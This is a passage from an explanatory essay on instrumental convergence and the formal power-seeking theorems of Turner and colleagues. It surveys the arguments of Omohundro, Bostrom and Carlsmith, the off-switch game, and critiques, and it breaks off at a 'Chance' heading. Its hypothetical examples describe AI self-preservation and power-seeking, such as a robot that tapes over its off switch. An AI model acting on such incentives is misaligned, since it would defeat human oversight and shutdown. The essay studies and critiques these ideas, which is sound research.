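# Power-Seeking Theorems and Expertise in Judging Instrumental Convergence

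## Instrumental convergence and the terms needed to discuss it

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different agents would pursue the same means, because those means are useful for a wide range of final goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because of what it leads to. Money is a familiar human example, since people with very different goals can all use it. In writing about artificial intelligence, the means discussed include staying in operation, acquiring resources and gaining power. If the claim is true, an observer could predict something about how a machine will behave without knowing what the machine is for. Most of the argument for the claim is informal, but since at least 2015 a few researchers have also tried to prove versions of it as theorems.

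### The informal argument

The modern argument goes back to *The basic AI drives*, a conference paper by the computer scientist Omohundro (2008). Omohundro opens with a chess-playing robot and argues that even this seemingly harmless machine would be dangerous without very careful design. A later piece on his website, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), spells out the steps. If the robot ranks possible futures by the chess in them, it ranks a future in which it sits unplugged very low, because an unplugged robot wins no games. Preventing the unplugging therefore becomes a subgoal, even if nobody programs a survival instinct. A pure chess objective also includes no penalty for harming a person who tries to unplug the robot.

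In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gave an everyday example of instrumental convergence, a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it can't bring coffee if it has stopped working. Russell's shorter version, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, is quoted in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016).

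In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated the instrumental convergence thesis in the form that most later writers discuss. He also proposed the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Orthogonality alone would make a very intelligent machine's behaviour hard to predict, because the machine could have almost any final goal. But Bostrom argues that certain means would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This would make their behaviour somewhat more predictable.

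Bostrom lists five convergent instrumental goals. The first is self-preservation, because an agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists. The second is goal-content integrity, which means keeping its present final goals, because an agent that stops wanting something will stop working for it. Bostrom thinks this matters even more than survival to software, which can copy itself and has little reason to care about any particular copy. The other three are cognitive enhancement (better reasoning and decisions), technological perfection (more output from the same input) and resource acquisition. Even a modest goal might lead an agent to seek resources. An agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking that there are 32, and acquiring equipment for further checks, as long as checking doesn't interfere with anything else it cares about.

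That last condition is typical of the paper, which qualifies its claims more than its reputation suggests. Bostrom allows that an agent might rewrite its own goals to become a more trustworthy partner, that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence, and that a latecomer may find all accessible resources already taken. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, likewise excludes "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, though he considers them irrelevant to most real systems.

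### From useful means to catastrophic pursuit

Bostrom infers what an agent will probably do from what would help it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) separates these two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that there are things whose attainment would make success more likely for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a third, much stronger claim that these agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

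Thorstad uses bank robbery as an example. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. These other values restrain him even when there is no risk of prison. The chess robot in the older examples has no other values to restrain it. An argument that an agent will take power because power would help it therefore needs a premise about what else the agent cares about.

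In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow disputes a different step of the same inference. He writes that being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one. His reasons are practical rather than moral: he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he would probably fail. Whether a means is worth pursuing depends on the time and effort it takes, how likely it is to succeed, and what else the agent could be doing. Gallow imagines a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for that machine to stop and hoard resources or improve its own mind, because the milk would arrive later.

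He also warns about the word "incentivised", which is common in informal discussion. Saying that a machine "will be incentivised" to gain resources can mean that it would be better off with them, or that trying to get them is its rational course. A speaker can defend the first, weaker meaning when challenged but still draw conclusions from the second. The word "power" allows a similar shift in meaning. If power just means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, then it is useful to everyone by definition, but this does not imply that robots would seize power stations.

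A common reply is that a superintelligent machine could get all these things with little downside. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent does not want, so a claim that the downsides are small is already a claim about the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to leave open. This seems right about some downsides but too quick about others. Time and the risk of failure count against almost any plan, and greater ability plausibly reduces both, whatever the agent wants. But it would not reduce the kind of downside that stops Thorstad in the bank example.

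Much of the literature states only the weakest claim, that certain subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. Thorstad quotes several recent definitions of instrumental convergence that claim only this. Nearly everyone can accept it, but people disagree about Goal Pursuit, and even more about Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

### Where the claim sits in the case for existential risk

The best-known careful statement of the wider worry is a report written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy by Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. It has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, about what will happen by 2070:

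1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would bring them.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
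4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, doing (say) more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
5. This power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Instrumental convergence is part of the support for premises 3 and 4, rather than one of the six premises itself. Power-seeking is supposed to be likely because power serves so many goals, and safe systems are supposed to be hard to build because it is hard to find useful goals that power would not serve. Carlsmith's own formulation is narrower than Bostrom's. He says that when capable planning systems misbehave because something is wrong with their objectives, we should by default expect some of that misbehaviour to be power-seeking. He presents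 this as an empirical claim and describes a possible exception, in which a system that runs an electrical grid schemes to send all the current to one town but never considers plans that involve gaining power. Training might produce systems like that, but Carlsmith doubts that it would be easy, since the system would have to keep overlooking something evident from its own model of the world.

Carlsmith responds to the objection that most people are not especially power-hungry by arguing that circumstances explain much of their restraint. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This is a fair answer to Gallow's would-be billionaire, who was held back by effort and poor odds. It is a weaker answer to the bank robbery, where the money is already easy to take. For that case Carlsmith has to rely on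 his stipulation that the system's objectives are bad, and how bad they are likely to be is a question about training that we cannot answer by appealing to instrumental convergence.

Thorstad argues that premises 5 and 6 need Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Most of us pursue money sometimes, few of us rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity, so evidence for the mild behaviour is weak evidence for the extreme one. He may be asking for slightly more than the premises require. Thorstad's claim is about a wide range of agents, but Carlsmith's fourth premise is only about *some* deployed systems, and the fifth is about the combined power-seeking of many systems, none of which has to aim for total control. The argument still needs support for the step from ordinary power-seeking to the disempowerment of everyone, and Goal Realization does not provide it.

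Carlsmith cites as evidence an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with movable blocks and ramps. The agents were rewarded only for hiding or finding, but they learned to grab the blocks and ramps and lock them in place. The hiders even locked ramps that were useful only to the seekers. So agents can learn to control resources without being directly rewarded for it. But the game was simple, the blocks and ramps mattered a great deal to the score, and, as Carlsmith notes, nobody was training the agents to leave them alone.

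### A robot as a Markov decision process

Most of the theorems replace this informal description with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice that also underlies reinforcement learning, the training of software by reward. An MDP has *states*, the situations an agent can be in; *actions*, the things it can do in each state; *transitions*, the probabilities of each next state after an action; and a *reward*, a number attached to each state. The next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on earlier history. A coffee robot in a small office can serve as an example.

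| State | Reward per step | Available actions |
|---|---|---|
| Desk | 0.5 | stay; walk to the Corridor; switch itself off |
| Corridor | 0 | go back to the Desk; walk on to the Kitchen |
| Kitchen | 1 | stay; go back to the Corridor |
| Off | 0 | none: it remains Off |

Off is a *terminal state*, which no action can leave. This is the usual way to model shutdown. The reward column represents the final goal. This robot gets some reward at the Desk and more in the Kitchen, where the coffee is.

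A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. We compare policies by adding up the reward each one collects. Because the process never ends, we weight later rewards using a *discount rate* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward at the next step counts relative to the same reward now. A robot that passes through states with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on scores r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … . With γ = 0.9, staying at the Desk forever scores 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Walking to the Kitchen and staying there scores 0.5 at the Desk, 0 in the Corridor and 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1 in the Kitchen, for a total of 8.6. Switching off at once scores 0.5. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy scores higher, so here the optimal policy is to go to the Kitchen. With γ = 0.3, later rewards count for much less, and staying at the Desk is optimal, with a score of about 0.71 compared with 0.63 for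 going to the Kitchen.

Whether shutdown is optimal depends on the rewards and the layout of the states, and nothing in the formalism favours survival as such. If we swap the rewards of Kitchen and Off, for example, switching off immediately is worth 9.5 at γ = 0.9, more than anything else the robot can do. The theorems are about how often shutdown is optimal as the rewards vary.

To model Russell's story, we need to add a chance of being switched off. Suppose that someone in the Corridor switches the robot off one time in five as it walks on to the Kitchen. The trip is now worth 0.5 + 0.8 × 8.1 = 6.98. Suppose also that the robot can first tape over its switch, which takes one step and makes the rest of the walk safe. (This adds a fifth state, "Corridor with the switch taped", with reward 0.) That plan is worth 0.5 + 7.29 = 7.79, so the optimal policy disables the off switch. But if the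 person presses the switch only one time in twenty, walking straight on is worth about 8.2, which is more than 7.79, so the optimal policy leaves the switch alone. A protected switch would still be useful to the robot, which would score 8.6 if it could have one without the delay. This example illustrates Gallow's point about the milk and the gap between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit.

In this model, the person in the Corridor is only a source of bad luck. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot's incentives can change when it can learn about its objective from a person's decisions. In their game, the robot aims to do what is good for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let her decide. Suppose it thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the plan is worth +4 to her and a one-in-four chance that it is worth −4. Acting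 at once has an expected value of 2, and switching off has a value of 0. Letting her decide has an expected value of 3, provided she blocks the plan exactly when it is bad. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone. That reason weakens as the robot becomes more certain of what she wants, or as she becomes a worse judge (their example is a driverless car carrying a toddler, who should not be able to switch it off). So the coffee argument depends on the robot taking its objective as given, an assumption shared by the MDPs in the power-seeking theorems.

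### The question about expertise

Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily follows the chess argument and explains it to friends, while very clever adults dispute it somewhat heatedly. He ends the same short post by calling for a rigorous science of goal-driven systems, and welcomes a formal model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares as a start. Other researchers have since proved more theorems, the best known of them in a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Most people who hold opinions about AI risk don't know enough mathematics to read these theorems. Some of those people are professional or near-professional forecasters, and they tend to rate the danger much lower than specialists do.

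People who can read the power-seeking theorems might be able to judge instrumental convergence better than a careful reader of the informal argument. This could happen if the theorems establish something about Goal Pursuit or Catastrophic Goal Pursuit that the informal argument leaves open, or if they reveal an error that is hard to see in it. The theorems might also just restate in symbols what the careful reader already knew.

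## What the 2021 power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; final version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues asked what the best policy tends to look like when we know how a world works but not what the agent in it wants. They concluded that in Markov decision processes (MDPs) with certain symmetries, the best policy tends to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. Most of the difficulty lies in the word "tends", which they give an exact but rather weak meaning. In May 2023, Turner added a note to his post on these results, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims" but practically irrelevant to alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

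A toy world with seven states illustrates the narrow technical claims. A robot at Start can go to the Dock, which shuts it down, or to the Hallway, which leads to three rooms whose doors lock behind the robot.

| State | Where the robot can go next |
|---|---|
| Start | Dock or Hallway |
| Dock | Off |
| Off | nowhere: it remains Off |
| Hallway | Lab, Library or Garden |
| Lab, Library, Garden | nowhere: it remains in that room |

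Off and the three rooms are all terminal states, and nothing in the mathematics sets Off apart from the rooms.

### Options as visit distributions

To compare options before knowing the rewards, the paper separates what a policy does from what it is worth. A policy's *visit distribution* records how often the policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. For a policy π that starts in state s, it is

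f(γ) = Σ γᵗ × (the probability of being in each state at step t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The result is a list with one number per state. Three of the policies open to the coffee robot described earlier, starting at the Desk with γ = 0.9, have these visit distributions:

| Policy | Desk | Corridor | Kitchen | Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the Desk | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the Kitchen and stay | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 |
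| Switch off | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Each row adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. To get a policy's score, we multiply each entry by that state's reward and add the results. With rewards of 0.5, 0, 1 and 0, the Kitchen row gives 0.5 + 8.1 = 8.6, as before. If the rewards change, the table stays the same and we only need to redo this calculation.

In the paper, F(s) is the set of all visit distributions available from s, which formalizes the agent's options there. The coffee robot has five visit distributions available at the Desk but only one at Off, because every policy produces the same future from there.

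A visit distribution is *non-dominated* if, for some reward function and discount rate, it is strictly better than every other one. For example, if an agent can stay in either of two rooms or walk back and forth between them, walking back and forth is dominated because it is never strictly better than both alternatives, whatever the rewards. The theorems can ignore dominated visit distributions, and F_nd(s) denotes the non-dominated ones at s.

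The central definition compares two sets of options that involve different states. One set *contains a copy of* another if swapping some pairs of states, and leaving the rest alone, turns every option in the smaller set into one that exactly matches an option in the larger set at every step. In the toy world, the Dock offers one future, which is the Dock followed by Off forever. Swapping the Dock with the Hallway and Off with the Lab turns that future into the Hallway followed by the Lab forever, which is one of the Hallway's three futures. So the Hallway's options contain a copy of the Dock's, with two left over.

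### POWER and the worked example

Philosophers often understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and the paper turns this idea into a number. It starts with a probability distribution D over reward functions. For each reward function R, let V*(s, γ) be the most total reward the agent could collect from state s. Then

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions from D, of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

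Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s now, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1, when total reward usually grows without limit. It also turns the total into a weighted average of reward per step, starting from the next step. For the coffee robot at the Desk with its one reward function, the formula gives (0.1/0.9) × (8.6 − 0.5) = 0.9. This is the weighted average of a reward of 0 in the Corridor, with weight 0.1, and a reward of 1 in the Kitchen, with weight 0.9.

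The paper's worked example draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and compares three states.

- At shutdown, the agent gets the same reward forever. A uniform draw averages 1/2, so POWER is 1/2.
- A second state has two lasting options. The agent can stay where it is, or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. It picks whichever pays more, and the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3.
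- An intermediate state lets the agent stay where it is or step over to a neighbour, from which it must come straight back. If its own reward is higher, it stays. If the neighbour's is higher, it alternates. Either way it collects the larger of the two rewards on steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, and its own state's reward on steps 2, 4, 6 and so on. The odd steps have a combined weight of 1/(1 + γ) and the even steps γ/(1 + γ), so POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

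At γ = 0.5 the intermediate value is about 0.61. It approaches 2/3 for a very impatient agent, which cares almost only about the next step, and 7/12 (about 0.58) for a very patient one. The ranking of the three states is the same at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, and it matches how most people would rank them by how much control they give the agent.

An action *seeks more POWER* than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. In the toy world with uniform rewards, the Dock has POWER 1/2 and the Hallway has POWER 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws, so going to the Hallway seeks more POWER than going to the Dock. This definition depends only on where the actions lead, so the robot need not represent power or want it.

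The paper also proves that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. For example, if an agent can walk between two rooms in one step either way, moving from one to the other changes its POWER by at most 0.01 when γ = 0.99. For a patient agent, the steps that greatly change POWER are therefore ones it can't easily undo, such as shutdown.

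*Empowerment*, an older alternative to POWER from information theory, equals the logarithm of the number of observations an agent can reach in n steps in a simple deterministic world. Turner and colleagues object that someone has to choose n, and they give an example in which the answer reverses depending on whether n is odd or even. POWER, in turn, assumes that the agent finds the best policy. They point out that there is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery.

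### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

POWER still depends on D. If D assigns probability 1 to a reward function that is 1 at Off and 0 everywhere else, no state in the toy world has more POWER than Off. We could choose independent uniform rewards, as in the worked example, but a critic could choose another distribution and get a different answer.

Turner and colleagues avoid choosing by taking any reward function and considering every way of reassigning its values among the states. The resulting set of reward functions is the original function's *orbit*. If the seven states of the toy world have seven different rewards, the orbit has 7! = 5,040 members. The orbit of "1 at Off, 0 elsewhere" has only seven, one for each state that could hold the 1.

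Probability distributions over reward functions also have orbits. If D draws every state's reward independently from the same distribution, reassigning the rewards among states leaves D unchanged, so its orbit contains only D.

Now take two quantities f₁ and f₂ that depend on the reward function, such as the POWER of two states. The claim that f₁ is at least as large as f₂ *for most reward functions*, written f₁ ≥_most f₂, means that in every orbit

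(number of members with f₁ > f₂) ≥ (number of members with f₁ < f₂).

The paper compares this to a vote in which each member of the orbit votes for the option it favours, and members for which f₁ = f₂ abstain. The claim has to hold in every orbit, including the orbit of "1 at Off, 0 elsewhere", but a tied vote is enough. Every member of an orbit gets one vote, although the paper concedes in a footnote that some members may be likelier than others in practice. Thorstad calls the whole construction the Orbital Markov Model.

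### Results that hold at every discount rate

Proposition 6.6 is about states. In words, a state with more options has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. In symbols:

If F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥_most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1.

Proposition 6.9 is about actions. F(s | a) denotes the options at s that begin with action a. When F(s | a) contains a copy of F(s | a′), the proposition's two parts both hold for every γ from 0 to 1.

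1. If the agent can't get back to s after taking a′, then a seeks more POWER than a′ for most reward functions.
2. If the agent at s can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions, then P(a is optimal) ≥_most P(a′ is optimal).

For a single known reward function, the "probability" in part 2 is 1 if some optimal policy takes the action and 0 if none does.

Both propositions have a further clause for the case where the larger set really is larger, with a non-dominated option left over after the copying. In that case, the reverse claim is false for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. This means that the smaller set loses the vote in at least one orbit, though not necessarily in every orbit.

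In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, Turner illustrates Proposition 6.9 with a trip to the grocery store. You can first phone a friend and either ask for a lift or say that you hate them. After the insult, you can still do everything you could have done after the request, except get the lift. The options after the insult therefore fit inside the options after the request, and asking for the lift tends to be optimal however much you care about the future. The paper mentions a robot walking through a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase straight away strictly reduces the robot's options, which suggests that optimal policies tend to avoid doing so.

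The first part of Proposition 6.9 is about which means would be useful, which makes it a formal relative of Goal Realization. The second part is about what an optimal agent would do, so it is closer to Goal Pursuit. One does not imply the other. The paper's appendix describes a fork where, with independent uniform rewards and a very patient agent, one move leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the second move is optimal twice as often. Seeking POWER is therefore suboptimal for most goals in that environment. So "optimal policies tend to seek power" isn't true by definition, and Turner and colleagues have to prove it separately for each kind of environment.

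### Why the proof works

The proof rests on one idea, which is to swap the rewards of the states that the copying pairs up. Take a reward function that favours shutdown in the toy world:

| | Dock | Hallway | Off | Lab | Library | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| After the swap | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 2 |

The swap exchanges Off with the Lab and the Dock with the Hallway. Before the swap, Off is the best final state, so the robot should go to the Dock. After the swap, the Lab is the best final state, so the robot should go to the Hallway.

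This works for any reward function R that makes the Dock strictly better. We call the swapped version R′ and compare the best each route can achieve.

1. The Hallway under R′ is worth at least as much as the Dock under R, because the Hallway has a copy of everything the Dock offers, and the swap has moved the rewards onto that copy.
2. The Dock under R is worth strictly more than the Hallway under R. This is our assumption.
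3. The Hallway under R is worth at least as much as the Dock under R′, by the same reasoning as in step 1 with the roles of R and R′ exchanged.

So under R′ the Hallway is strictly better than the Dock. In the example, the final rewards satisfy 10 ≥ 10 > 6 ≥ 4.

Applying the swap twice restores the original rewards, so the swap can't turn two different reward functions into the same one. Each reward function in the orbit that favors the Dock therefore has its own partner that favors the Hallway, so at least as many favor the Hallway as favor the Dock.

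The argument doesn't work equally well in reverse. If the reward is 9 for the Library, 2 for the Lab and 1 for Off, the Hallway is better. Swapping the rewards of Off and the Lab still leaves the Library with the highest reward, so the Hallway is still better. More reward functions favour the Hallway than oppose it because of cases like this one, where the highest reward belongs to an option with no counterpart on the other side.

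The proof requires only an exact copy and a swap that doesn't disturb any third course of action the agent might prefer to the two being swapped. The extra condition in part 2 of Proposition 6.9 ensures that the swap doesn't do this. The proof doesn't refer to survival, resources or the agent's psychology.

### Results for long-run average reward

The exact copies that Proposition 6.9 requires are rare. Suppose the toy world had no Dock, and a button at Start led straight to Off. The proposition would no longer apply, because exchanging states cannot turn a future that reaches its final state in one step into one that takes two. Turner told AXRP that the proposition depends on "a pretty delicate graphical requirement".

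The paper's main theorem avoids this problem by considering only where the agent ends up. It replaces visit distributions with *recurrent state distributions*, or RSDs, which give the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. Formally, an RSD is the limit of (1 − γ) × f(γ) as γ approaches 1. Every future in the toy world ends with the robot staying in one state forever, so Start has four RSDs, one each for Off, the Lab, the Library and the Garden. The Dock and the Hallway have no weight in any of these RSDs, because the share of time the robot spends in them approaches zero.

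An agent that maximises *average reward* cares only about RSDs. Theorem 6.13 says that such agents tend to end up in the larger of two sets of long-run outcomes:

Let D and D′ be two sets of RSDs available from s. If D contains a copy of D′, and no other non-dominated RSD from s visits any state that D or D′ visits, then P(D is average-optimal) ≥_most P(D′ is average-optimal).

Here P(D is average-optimal) is the probability that some policy with the best possible average reward ends up in one of the outcomes in D. Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state x in which the agent could remain forever:

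Suppose an agent could remain forever in state x, and could also remain forever in at least one other state. Then, for at least half of the permutations of any reward distribution over states, some outcome other than x is at least as likely to be average-optimal as x is.

In both cases, the reverse claim fails if the larger set has an extra suitable outcome. For the corollary, a third state in which the agent could remain is enough.

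| Result | What it compares | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | POWER of two states | every γ from 0 to 1 |
| Proposition 6.9 | POWER and optimality of two actions | every γ from 0 to 1 |
| Theorem 6.13 | optimality of two sets of long-run outcomes | average reward only |
| Corollary 6.14 | one lasting state against all other outcomes | average reward only |

The corollary applies to every lasting state, not just shutdown. In the toy world, it implies that the robot tends not to end up in the Lab, just as it tends not to end up Off. Another example in the paper is a robot idling in the middle of a room. The robot tends not to idle forever on that spot, but it may well pass over the spot on its way somewhere else. It can't pass through shutdown, because entering a terminal state means staying there. An agent that tends not to end up shut down must therefore also tend not to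 enter shutdown, and this extra step turns a fairly unremarkable result about lasting states into one about avoiding shutdown.

The restriction to average reward matters a good deal because an agent that maximizes it will accept any finite delay or loss of reward to get a better final outcome. We saw earlier that the coffee robot, with γ = 0.9 and a one-in-twenty chance of someone switching it off, does better to walk straight to the Kitchen than to stop and tape over its switch. Under average reward, walking straight there is worth 0.95 and taping the switch first is worth 1, so the robot should tape the switch, however small the risk and however long the taping takes. Average reward therefore gives no weight to the time and effort on which Gallow's objection rests, and it can't express a goal like his milk-delivery machine's, where only speed matters.

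"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" partly extends its average-reward results to discount rates near 1. POWER changes continuously with the discount rate γ, so an action that seeks strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1 also does so at every discount rate close enough to 1. The paper doesn't prove the corresponding claim about which actions tend to be *optimal* near γ = 1, and leaves it to future work.

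### Probabilities in the toy world

The theorems give comparisons rather than probabilities. To get a probability, we have to choose a distribution over reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero.

In the long run, only the four terminal states matter. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best for one draw in four, and one of the rooms is best for the other three. A robot that values only the next state's reward compares the Dock with the Hallway, which are equally likely to have the higher reward. The three rooms beyond the Hallway don't affect its choice.

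Between these extremes, the probability depends on the shape of the distribution. With uniform rewards, as the robot becomes more patient, the probability that shutting down at the Dock is optimal falls from 50% to 32.5% at γ = 0.5, and then toward 25%. It stays this high because there are only three rooms. With 99 rooms, the long-run figure would be 1%.

These figures do agree with the theorems. When rewards are independent and identically distributed, the orbit has only one member, so a comparison that holds for most of the orbit must hold for that distribution. If the distribution is also continuous and the larger set has at least one extra option, the proofs show that the inequality is strict at every γ between 0 and 1. "Tends to be optimal" comes closest to its everyday meaning in this case.

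### Pac-Man

The paper's best-known example is the video game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze eating pellets and dies if caught by a ghost. The example keeps the rules of movement but drops the score, and considers what an agent should do as the reward function varies over all possible assignments of rewards to game states. A ghost is waiting on the left, so going left leads immediately to a "game over" terminal state, which shows the final configuration of the board. If the player goes in other directions, thousands of other long-run outcomes are still reachable, including cycles through the maze and deaths on later levels.

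Corollary 6.14 applies directly. The player could remain in many other states, none of which is reachable by going left, so for most reward functions a policy with the best average reward doesn't go left. Turner explained the swap to AXRP using an agent that likes dying to this particular ghost. Exchanging the reward of that ending with the reward of, say, dying on level 53 produces an agent that wants to stay alive until level 53. There are many later endings to exchange with and only one immediate death, so agents tend to play reasonably well in the early game even though almost none of their reward functions resembles the real score.

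The agents tend to avoid the ghost because being caught would confine them to one ending early, while others are still available, not because death is bad for them. Many of them are heading for some other "game over" screen, where they will stay forever.

The example also depends on what the game-over screen shows. Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast, asked what would happen if every game ended on the same blank screen, with no score and no board. Turner replied that the average-reward result would then give agents no particular tendency to stay alive, even though the ghosts would be just as deadly. Early and late deaths would lead to the same terminal state, so a late death would no longer count as a separate option. Turner suggested looking in that case at agents with a discount rate just below 1, which care about the states they pass through as well as the final one. Filan took the case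 as a sign that agents concerned only with average reward are a poor model of what smart agents would do, and Turner agreed.

In a later post, *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner uses the same game to argue that the agent's implementation and the dynamics of the task determine the choice of model, not the analyst. On that view, what the final screen shows is a fact about the game. Anyone applying the theorem still has to get that fact right first, and most people thinking about the danger from ghosts wouldn't think to check it.

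### How much "most" guarantees

In everyday English, "most" suggests a comfortable majority. The formal version guarantees only that the larger set doesn't lose the count.

In the toy world, the majority is much larger than the theorem's proof needs. Suppose the seven rewards are all different and only the long run matters. Off has the highest reward of the four terminal states in 1,260 of the orbit's 5,040 members, and one of the rooms has it in the other 3,780, a three-to-one majority. Exchanging Off with the Lab produces only the 1,260 members in which the Lab is best, but this is enough to prove the theorem, because a tie of 1,260 to 1,260 would satisfy the definition. This single swap doesn't count the remaining 2,520 members, in which the Library or the Garden is best.

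Ties weaken the guarantee further. A reward function that assigns 0 to one state and 1 to the other six has an orbit of seven members. When Off has reward 0, ending up in one of the rooms is strictly better in the long run. In the other six cases, Off and at least two of the rooms have reward 1, so shutting down is as good as anything else. The theorem holds because shutdown is strictly worse for one member and strictly better for none, yet shutdown is an optimal outcome for six of the seven reward functions. The paper's lemma correctly states the general guarantee, which is that in each orbit, the larger set does *at least as well* as the smaller for at least half of the members.

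The results also cover only pairwise comparisons. In the worked example, shutdown has less POWER than the intermediate state for most reward functions, and the intermediate state has less than the one with two lasting options. The whole ranking need not hold for most reward functions, because the members of an orbit that satisfy the first comparison may not be the ones that satisfy the second.

Larger majorities are plausible when one set of options is much larger than another, since there are then many possible swaps instead of one. The 2021 paper leaves open whether an environment with a million suitable swaps must produce a stronger tendency than an environment with only one. By the time of the podcast, Turner said he had a result with quantitative bounds, showing that the vast majority of any objective's rearrangements would have power-seeking incentives. The 2021 theorems don't contain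 those bounds, so they don't show that a randomly chosen goal would very probably lead an agent to resist shutdown. That conclusion also requires assumptions about how many options the agent has and how likely each reward function is.

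## The environments to which the theorems apply

In a talk to Harvard Effective Altruism in March 2022, Carlsmith mentioned the power-seeking theorems as formal support for his argument. For a large class of objectives, he said, a system has a strong reason to reach states that give it many more options. A commenter called Ofer objected under the transcript that the main theorems have limits which the paper doesn't reasonably explain. When someone asked for details, Ofer listed them:

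- The theorems generally don't apply to stochastic environments, in which chance helps to determine the next state.
- They may not apply if the state graph has cycles, meaning that the agent can return to a state it has left.
- In particular, they don't apply in states from which the agent can take a reversible action.

If all this were right, the theorems would cover very little, because chance affects almost everything and we can undo most of our everyday actions. Turner and Ofer had already debated this in a long online thread without agreeing on much. Small examples settle much of the dispute, and most of them can use the earlier toy world. Its robot begins at Start and chooses between the Dock, which leads to Off, and the Hallway, which leads to the Lab, the Library or the Garden. The robot stays permanently in whichever of those three it enters.

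### What the agent can see and what a state includes

The theorems assume that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent always knows which one it is in. The first assumption matters because the definition of "most" relies on counting the members of an orbit, and counting often can't show which of two infinite groups is larger. It is a mild restriction, since any environment that runs on a computer has finitely many states.

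The assumption that the agent knows the state is stronger, and Turner and colleagues warn that agents can observe only part of the state in many real tasks. If someone takes the signs off the three doors in the Hallway and shuffles the rooms behind them, the robot can still enter the Hallway, but it gets a random room. The three rooms no longer count as separate options because the robot can't choose between them. With independent uniform rewards and a patient robot, shutdown is then best for 50% of draws instead of 25%, the same as if the Hallway led to a single room.

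What a state includes also matters, because rewards attach to states. Ofer pointed out that we can add a log of the agent's actions to any environment. In the toy world, suppose that the robot's software presses one of three buttons on its second move. In the Hallway, the buttons open the three doors. At the Dock, their only effect is that a recorder logs which one the software pressed. Off is now three final states, one for each log entry, which equals the number of rooms. The tendency to avoid shutdown therefore disappears, even though the robot is still shut down in all three Off states.

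Turner agreed that most goals defined over such logged states favour no particular action, but he thought the log was unrealistic. A security camera also records what a robot does, he argued, but a destroyed robot can't affect what the camera films, so the usual argument for staying alive still applies. Ofer replied that the agent's body could instead be shut in a box while its software kept choosing actions and the recorder kept running. Turner's answer seems sound for machines that stop computing when they stop acting. For other machines, the result depends on which differences between outcomes the states include, as it does with the blank game-over screen in Pac-Man.

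### Chance

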